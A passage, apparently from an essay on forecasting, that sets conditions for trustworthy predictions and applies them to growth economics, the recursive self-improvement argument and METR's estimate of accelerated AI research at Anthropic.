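- They have checked what other abstractions that fit the same past imply about the new case, and have lowered their confidence if the answers differ.
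- They say what result would count against them, and by when.
- They estimate the chance that something else will matter first.

Growth economics does fairly well on the second condition but badly on the third, because economists have never observed an economy without human researchers. The argument for recursive self-improvement does well on the third condition but badly on the second. Yudkowsky very clearly identified the step that would change, but he already knew the outcomes of his main examples, such as compilers and EURISKO.

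AI research at companies such as Anthropic now offers a case near enough to test both. METR estimated that the pace there had doubled. Someone who thinks the loop is still gaining strength might predict that it will reach four times the old pace by October 2027, while someone who thinks Anthropic has reached a new steady pace should predict that it will stay near twice the old pace. METR's estimate was uncertain enough that a similar study in a year might only just distinguish these predictions, if both people write them down now.
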